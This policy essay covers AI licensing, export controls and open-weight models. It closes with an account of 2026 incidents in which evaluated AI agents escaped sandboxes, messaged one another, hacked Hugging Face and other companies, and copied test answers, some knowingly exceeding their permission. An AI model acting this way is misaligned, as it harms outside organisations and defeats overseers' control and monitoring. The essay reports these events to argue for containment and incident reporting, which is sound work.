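The 2026 framework shows signs of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while companies not invited to the August briefing had to rely on leaks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". According to Just Security, the largest companies may be happy with a system of private deals because they can expect to influence it.

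But the controls hurt two of the leading developers and spared their smaller rivals, which the theory of capture would not predict. The list of trusted partners looks more like a privilege. By August about 100 organisations had early access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A bank on the list could find and repair flaws in its software weeks before a competitor could.

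Published criteria and a chance for outsiders to comment would remove some of these advantages, but the regulator would depend just as much on what the companies know. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore partly an argument against licensing itself, and anyone who wants licences should also want the government to have its own well-paid technical staff.

### Political favour

When the administration imposed the controls, it had been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a disagreement over the use of the company's models on classified military systems. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or from a wish to crush a company the government disliked.

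The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the security concern was real. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. Officials could answer that they had asked Anthropic first. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot decide between these explanations, and the government cannot prove that it acted honestly, even if it did.

The Center for American Progress warns that a president could, for example, secretly name his own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the opposition. When Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner worried that officials might use the reviews to press companies to change their products for partisan reasons.

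This objection applies mainly to power without rules. Officials would find it much harder to favour a friend if they had to apply a public standard and give written reasons that a rival could challenge in court. Some of the danger would remain under any licensing law, because the president appoints the people who run the agency. Congress could try to make the agency independent, but the Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss agency leaders whom Congress had meant to protect.

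### Delay

Any review before release delays the product's benefits. This counts against any form of licensing, but how much depends on the length of the delay. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release. The FDA aims to decide on most new medicines about ten months after it accepts an application, and a delay that long would span several generations of AI models.

Staff numbers matter as well as legal limits. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, the agency would have about six reviews in progress at any time if each took 90 days, or about two if each took 30.

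A deadline protects developers only if missing it has consequences. De Mooy proposes that once the deadline passes, the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and explains why. American drug law once worked like this. In 1960 a company could sell a new medicine if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, doubted that the drug was safe and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. This kept thalidomide off the American market until doctors elsewhere had linked it to birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

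However, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter law had reduced the number of new medicines by more than half. A licensing agency has a standing reason to be too slow, because officials take the blame when a product they approved causes a disaster, but patients rarely find out about a treatment that never arrived.

Releasing a model automatically when the agency misses its deadline seems reasonable for closed models, because the agency can still suspend a model that turns out to be dangerous. It would be a poor rule for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

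### No agreed test of safety

The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its model approved. Anthropic's experience supports this complaint. The company acknowledged that no model is jailbreak-proof, and argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a model. It also admitted that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

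Anthropic has since proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are helping to draft. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first criterion. A published standard like this might have prevented the shutdown, or at least shown what the two sides disagreed about.

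For hacking, the objection is mostly to licensing without published criteria, because testers can compare what an attacker achieves with and without a new model, and a regulator could set a limit on the difference. For loss of control, there is no comparable test of whether a model is hiding its aims, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods would apply equally to a government agency that used them. Publishing an inadequate test would make the test fairer to developers but no better at finding danger. The objection therefore applies to licensing itself for one of the risks that led Bengio and Hinton to want it. They would count the uncertainty against the developer, which is defensible, but the agency would then be refusing licences based on judgement more than evidence.

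### What American law allows

A president cannot create a licensing system without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Just Security notes that Trump's order invokes no statute and expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory version of it.

The June controls rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports. The department also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Protect Democracy says the department had never used this power to control access to a model. The department's earlier guidance had generally treated letting foreigners use software on an American server as a service, which needed no export licence. Since 2022 the Supreme Court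 has also required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims powers of vast economic and political importance. The government could reply that judges usually give it more freedom in matters of national security.

The 2018 law also exempts export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. That makes export controls convenient for officials who want to act quickly, but a poor substitute for licensing. Legion LegalTech sued over the June controls on 23 June, and the department lifted them a week later. An order can therefore cause harm and end before any judge has ruled on it. A licensing law passed by Congress would remove the objection about authority and could restore ordinary court review.

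Free speech is a harder problem, because the First Amendment makes courts very suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. In the 1990s a mathematics student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court in California, and then an appeals panel, found that the program's source code was speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide.

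Opponents of licensing argue that AI models deserve the same protection as source code. The analogy is imperfect, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model. In 2001 an appeals court in New York allowed a ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. On the same reasoning, a licence that depended on a model's ability to attack computer networks might survive, but one that depended on the political content of its answers almost certainly would not. A researcher who publishes a model's weights has a better claim to be speaking than a company that sells access to a closed service.

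The Constitution allows some licensing of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend any refusal, and that the court must rule promptly. Later decisions also require definite standards. The government's conduct in June 2026 would have failed nearly all of these tests, but a careful statute could pass them. The First Amendment is therefore mainly an obstacle to licensing without safeguards, though it might block all licensing of open-weight models.

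### The licensing law that supporters propose

Anthropic objected to the June order but still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would give the executive branch temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. De Mooy's proposal is the most specific.

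| | De Mooy's proposal | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need review | Published categories of dangerous ability, with secret technical details | Secret threshold; main terms undefined |
| Time limit | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a legal power | Up to 30 days; no published rule on extensions or expiry |
| Decision | One of a fixed list of outcomes, with written reasons | No published reasons for the June controls |
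| Early access | Published criteria for choosing partners | Unpublished list and criteria |
| Appeal | Review by another government authority | Private negotiation |
| Public record | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | All 30 requested records withheld |

The proposal assumes that a government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy points out that export law has done this for decades. The rules on encryption stated the key lengths that triggered controls, so companies could tell whether the controls applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI rule could similarly name the ability to break into a defended network unaided as a trigger, without revealing which network the testers use.

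This approach is better than the administration's, but De Mooy's appeal to another government authority would be weak protection against a president who controls both. The court review that the Center for American Progress wants is essential, and it would have to be fast, because a ruling a year later would do little for a company whose model is already obsolete. The FRONTIER Act requires hearings and time limits for suspensions but keeps most companies from going to court until the final order.

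Legislators would also have to decide how any such law treats open models. The administration's framework excludes them, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown. Approval before release matters most for open models because nobody can withdraw them afterward, but the developer's free-speech claim is also strongest for them.

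## The July 2026 letter for open-weight models

The export controls of June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off access to its models. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The US government faced this problem a month later with Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released on 16 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

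Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that some officials again wanted to effectively ban Chinese models. In 2025 they had considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared for innovation had stopped these plans, but some of them had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that the new options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

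Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had more than 50 signatories at first, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

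### The signatories' interests

Most of the prominent signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to those models through their cloud services. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Replit's president, Michele Catasta, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

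OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter late, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Both companies sell closed models and face cheaper Chinese competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the Anthropic website that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That is a strong argument against the ban officials were considering, even if Anthropic did lobby for restrictions.

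The administration backed off, stating in its framework for testing new models that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework did not settle how Chinese models would be treated.

### From Mozilla's statement to the companies' letter

The letter's safety argument goes back at least to October 2023, when Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on the eve of the Bletchley summit. 1,821 people signed it, including LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Marietje Schaake, who later helped to lead the drafting of the EU's safety rules for the largest models. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but called openness "an antidote, not a poison", arguing that people can abuse closed models too and that public scrutiny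 makes technology safer.

In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models. That July a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act, but found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

The 2026 letter repeats the argument about scrutiny but gives more space to American prosperity and leadership. The companies ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A White House official had just accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model this way, though Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's gains.

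Individuals signed the statement, many of them academics and campaigners, while companies signed the letter. The models had changed even more than the signatories. The best open models of 2023 were well behind OpenAI's GPT-4, so defending their release required much less confidence about safety than defending the release of Kimi K3 or its successors.

### The case for openness

The claims about access and lower cost are the easiest to support. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Companies can also run open models on their own machines, where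 the developer cannot change or withdraw them. Many people evidently value these advantages. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The claim about competition is also sound. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside the government, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Even Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition for some uses. But the companies recommend cheap, specialised models for everyday work and "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would therefore preserve most of these economic benefits, at least until ordinary models became as capable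 as the ones it originally covered.

The third claim is that outsiders can make open models safer by studying them. AISI does some research that requires access to weights, and scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. A closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never learn about. But a law could also give selected auditors access to a closed model's weights, as Bengio and Hinton proposed in 2024. Many more people can examine a published model without needing approval, but some will be looking for ways to misuse it.

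The companies also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. American models refused to help investigate the attack because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to an account in Lawfare, the investigation took hours instead of days, and sensitive data stayed inside the company. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

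Attackers can use the same abilities. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the newer GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Open models probably help an organisation with good engineers and quick updates, such as Hugging Face, but they may well leave the hospital worse off.

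### Zuckerberg and the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the broadest argument in a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July and in Meta's longer essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few companies, a government or an AI system itself will control superintelligence. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He wants many AI systems, serving people with different aims, to keep one another in check.

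The comparison works best where the two sides have similar means of attack and defence, as in a lawsuit. It works badly for biological weapons, because a million well-intentioned people with good models cannot quickly stop a virus that one person has released. Zuckerberg acknowledges there are few precedents for judging this risk. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change course if harmful examples began to appear, but with an engineered pandemic the first example could already be a disaster.

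Publishing weights also distributes power less evenly than it seems to, since a government or a large company can run millions of copies of a model while a citizen can run only a few. In 2024 Zuckerberg presented this as an advantage, because large institutions could use their computing power to police small-scale criminals. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg now worries that a self-improving AI system could become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing capacity for people to outweigh it, which would also suit Meta's business.

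Meta's own record is mixed. In 2025 it delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. In August 2026 it resumed open releases with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

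### Why strict rules bear hardest on open release

The July letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". If the developer finds a weakness, it can publish a better version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, so it cannot report an attack to the authorities if it never learns of it. A closed developer could meet a duty to monitor misuse by hiring staff and writing software, but an open developer could comply only by not publishing the weights.

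Safeguards are also much weaker once people can modify the model. The developer of a closed model can filter each request and answer. In an open model, most of the remaining protection comes from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often reverse easily. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. A safety case for an open model therefore has to show that the model would be acceptable with its safeguards removed. Lawmakers must also decide who is responsible for altered copies, which SB 1047 tried to settle with a cost threshold for fine-tuning.

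Researchers are looking for safeguards that last. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and AISI removed material on biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, though it could still use such information if someone supplied it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, lists 16 unsolved problems. Solving enough of them would make strict rules much easier for open developers to meet.

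### Marginal risk

Defenders of openness want regulators to consider only marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a new model available minus the expected harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor first describes a specific threat, then establishes how easily people could carry it out with existing tools and how well existing defences would stop them. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help as the model, the marginal risk is close to zero.

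For hacking, the result depends heavily on which models a new one is compared with. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 just before its weights were due for release. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average. The best closed American models completed 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, completed 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

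For a criminal whom the closed models' developers would block, the fairer comparison is between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and the increase in capability is substantial. Kimi K3 seems to add little next to the closed models, but the testers had switched off the filters that the public versions of those models have. The closed models' developers can also ban attackers, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The marginal risk for a weakly defended company was therefore real, though the test cannot show how many attacks would follow.

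For biological weapons, the existing evidence suggests a smaller increase and a much larger possible loss. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with about 150 novices in a laboratory. Those with access to AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the main tasks than those with only the internet. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, later judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons, and a low but very uncertain risk of helping to produce new ones.

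These findings do not show that today's open models have made such weapons easy to build. However, Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. A trial of 2025 models is also weak evidence about those of 2027. Since nobody could withdraw an open model if a later study found a large effect, a regulator has good reason to demand more evidence about biological risks than about hacking.

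Another problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next. In August 2025 OpenAI published its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard a "moving target". Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the chance of a serious attack by no more than 10 percent over existing models. If ten successive releases each raise it by the full 10 percent, the chance grows to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1 to the tenth power), even though every release passed the test. The regulator could prevent this by also setting a fixed upper limit, but it would then have to estimate the total risk, which the marginal test was meant to make unnecessary.

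### Bengio's and Hinton's objections

Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He argues that training a frontier model is too expensive for most criminals, but adapting a published one to a harmful purpose costs very little. The comparison is too strong for any current open model, since none can destroy a city. But he is right about the cost, and his point matters more as the models improve.

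Bengio accepts that open release is good for most models. He objects to letting a company's chief executive decide alone to release a model that could be very dangerous, because the decision is irreversible and the people who bear the risk have no say in it. He shares the open-source movement's fear of concentrated power, but his remedy is international cooperation, with public institutions overseeing the few companies that have the most capable models. He called for cooperation after Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*.

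Open-source advocates reply that such institutions do not exist yet and that governments can abuse power too, as the secrecy of the June controls suggests. They add that thieves can steal closed weights, so keeping a model closed does not guarantee control of it. They also doubt that restrictions in one country achieve much when a developer in another will publish a similar model a few months later. This last argument depends on how closely the open models match the restricted ones, and on whether foreign governments keep allowing their release.

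### How far open models trail closed ones

| Who measured it, and when | Abilities tested | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

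The estimates differ partly because the testers used different tasks and models, so they do not show clearly whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. All the estimates are well under a year, but they compare released models, so the gap with the best models inside the closed companies may be larger.

If a law covers only closed models and open ones are six months behind, the law delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about six months. AISI calls this period a preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Six months is useful for updating software but far too short to prepare a health service for a new kind of pandemic. Regulators can also use the gap to study a new ability in a closed model before deciding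 whether anyone should release an open model that has it.

Government policy could widen the gap. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A person quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) said that if Moonshot lost all such access, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of about six months. Amodei supports such controls and wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

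China may also restrict open release. In October it proposed export controls on core technology for models that use at least 10^26 training operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would not apply to access through apps and websites. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear what counts as exporting a model, so nobody can say how many open releases the rules would stop. But American opponents of regulation can no longer assume that China will publish whatever the United States restricts.

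### Exemptions, staged release and tests before publication

Amodei and several others want rules for the most capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for the rest. This would protect most academic and start-up projects, but the threshold has to measure how dangerous a model is, and one based on size would have caught Kimi K3 before the more dangerous GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet Epoch AI ranks it as the best open model at hacking. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and wrote in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected during post-training.

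Z.ai also provided an example of staged release. In August it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a head start while still letting everyone else have the model afterwards. But two weeks gives a hospital very little time to update its systems, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to stay registered while using the models most capable of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. A longer first stage would give defenders more time with little inconvenience to most users, who could meanwhile use the model through an app.

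Compulsory tests before publication would go further. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers demonstrate safety before each step towards openness, and the Just Security article would make access to the American market depend on passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. For an open model, testers would have to remove the safeguards and train the model for harmful tasks, because someone else will do so after publication. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which shows that a developer can run such tests and still release a model openly.

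Zuckerberg opposes even a month's delay, which he thinks could lose America its lead. He would instead give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials could repair weaknesses in critical systems while training continued. This is a good idea for both closed and open models, but it would not stop a company from publishing a model that turned out to be too dangerous. At Meta, the board would have to approve the safety criteria for releases and confirm that each model met them. Because Zuckerberg controls the company, the board is a weaker check than an outside regulator.

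Any testing law would be weakest against foreign developers. If a foreign model failed the tests, barring it from the American market would keep it off American cloud services but not off a criminal's computer. Amodei found the same weakness in a ban. He concludes that tests would have to be global and include China, and he thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has as much to lose as anyone. Within the United States, a refusal to let someone publish weights would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

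## The 2026 escapes from testing and the scientists' letter on containment

The developer of a closed model can in principle control where it runs and what it can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI lost that control during a test of its models, which broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar breaches. On 13 October Hinton, Bengio, Russell and more than 400 other scientists published an open letter asking for rules on containment, the technical limits on what a model can reach from the environment it runs in.

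### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, a model must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. The company had removed some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see the models' full ability. It ran the models in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that could install software packages but had no direct access to the internet.

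OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began to exchange messages, got onto the internet and looked for the answers. From 11 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

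Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions against it, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also used accounts on four other services. They gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them. Some noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their permission but continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

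In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and testing resumed. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

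OpenAI had a system that monitored models' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it tests its strongest models with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also locked away the research model, strengthened its sandboxes and paused some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

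### The other developers

Anthropic started checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

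These models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the test machines connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that they were not connected. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers, after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

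About one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. At that rate, a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several break-ins, so it needs a secure test environment even though they are rare.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests at once. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. By the end of September the company had reported a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

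Meta confirmed its own breach in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had got onto the internet after an error by Irregular and had attacked another company. A source told Mann that the model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta would not give more details (WUWM, 2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta contains its models, detects unusual activity and authorises tests with weaker safeguards.

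Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Infocom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also got round the limits of a test environment and copied the answers from a public website.

### What the scientists ask for

The letter had more than 400 signatures when it became news and 499 by the time Infocom counted them. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security. dpa-AFX reproduces its three demands:

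- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt reliable containment and "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks.
- Governments and experts should help set up an international body. It would write standards for models that need more access than an air gap allows, and keep a record of containment failures.
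- Developers must report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The events of the summer give good support to the demand for reporting. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI had described one, and then found intrusions that at least two of the victims had missed. With a registry, one company's report would routinely prompt others to check for similar breaches. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its summaries are AI-generated and draw on what is already public. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), for example, adds little to the press reports about Meta. Compulsory reporting would bring in cases that a company would rather keep quiet.

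Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, compared the proposed body to air accident investigation, from which the whole industry learns. He also said that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48.

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The United States also has a confidential system through which pilots report their own mistakes, and the regulator normally waives penalties for honest ones. The letter's summary of its aims leaves out this approach. The scientists want transparency "for both learning and accountability purposes", but these two aims can conflict. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its detailed account, and other developers may decide to write less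 down. A law could reduce the conflict by punishing concealment much more heavily than a promptly reported failure.

### Why the signatories distrust promises

Two weeks before the letter, the United States had chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the results. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* quotes a clause that directly addresses the summer's events, under which companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

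The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, though a company that breaks it risks its reputation. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

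The scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The accord illustrates the problem, because its signatories already had much of what it calls for. The newsletter AI Central, which generally suspects the big developers of using safety rules to shut out competitors, notes that all the signatories had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. Those arrangements did not prevent the breaches. None of the accord's four measures requires signatories to tell victims or the public about a breach, either.

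Even a precise promise can be hard for outsiders to enforce. OpenAI promised in its safety policy to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer thought the description fitted the attack on Hugging Face and asked OpenAI whether the promise applied. The company did not answer, though it later paused some training.

One point in favor of the voluntary approach is that OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their failures than any law required. But Meta published much less, which a voluntary system allowed. Even the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

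### Were these just engineering failures?

LeCun did not sign the letter. He considers the incidents engineering failures rather than evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree. They call some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and Walsh thinks isolating the tests and giving the models fewer permissions would have stopped some of them.

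LeCun's description fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, but OpenAI's less well. In the first two, someone had left the test machines connected, and Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The company also lists causes in the models' behaviour, such as cheating, persisting with impossible tasks and adopting goals from other agents. Both better barriers and models that gave up on impossible tasks would have helped.

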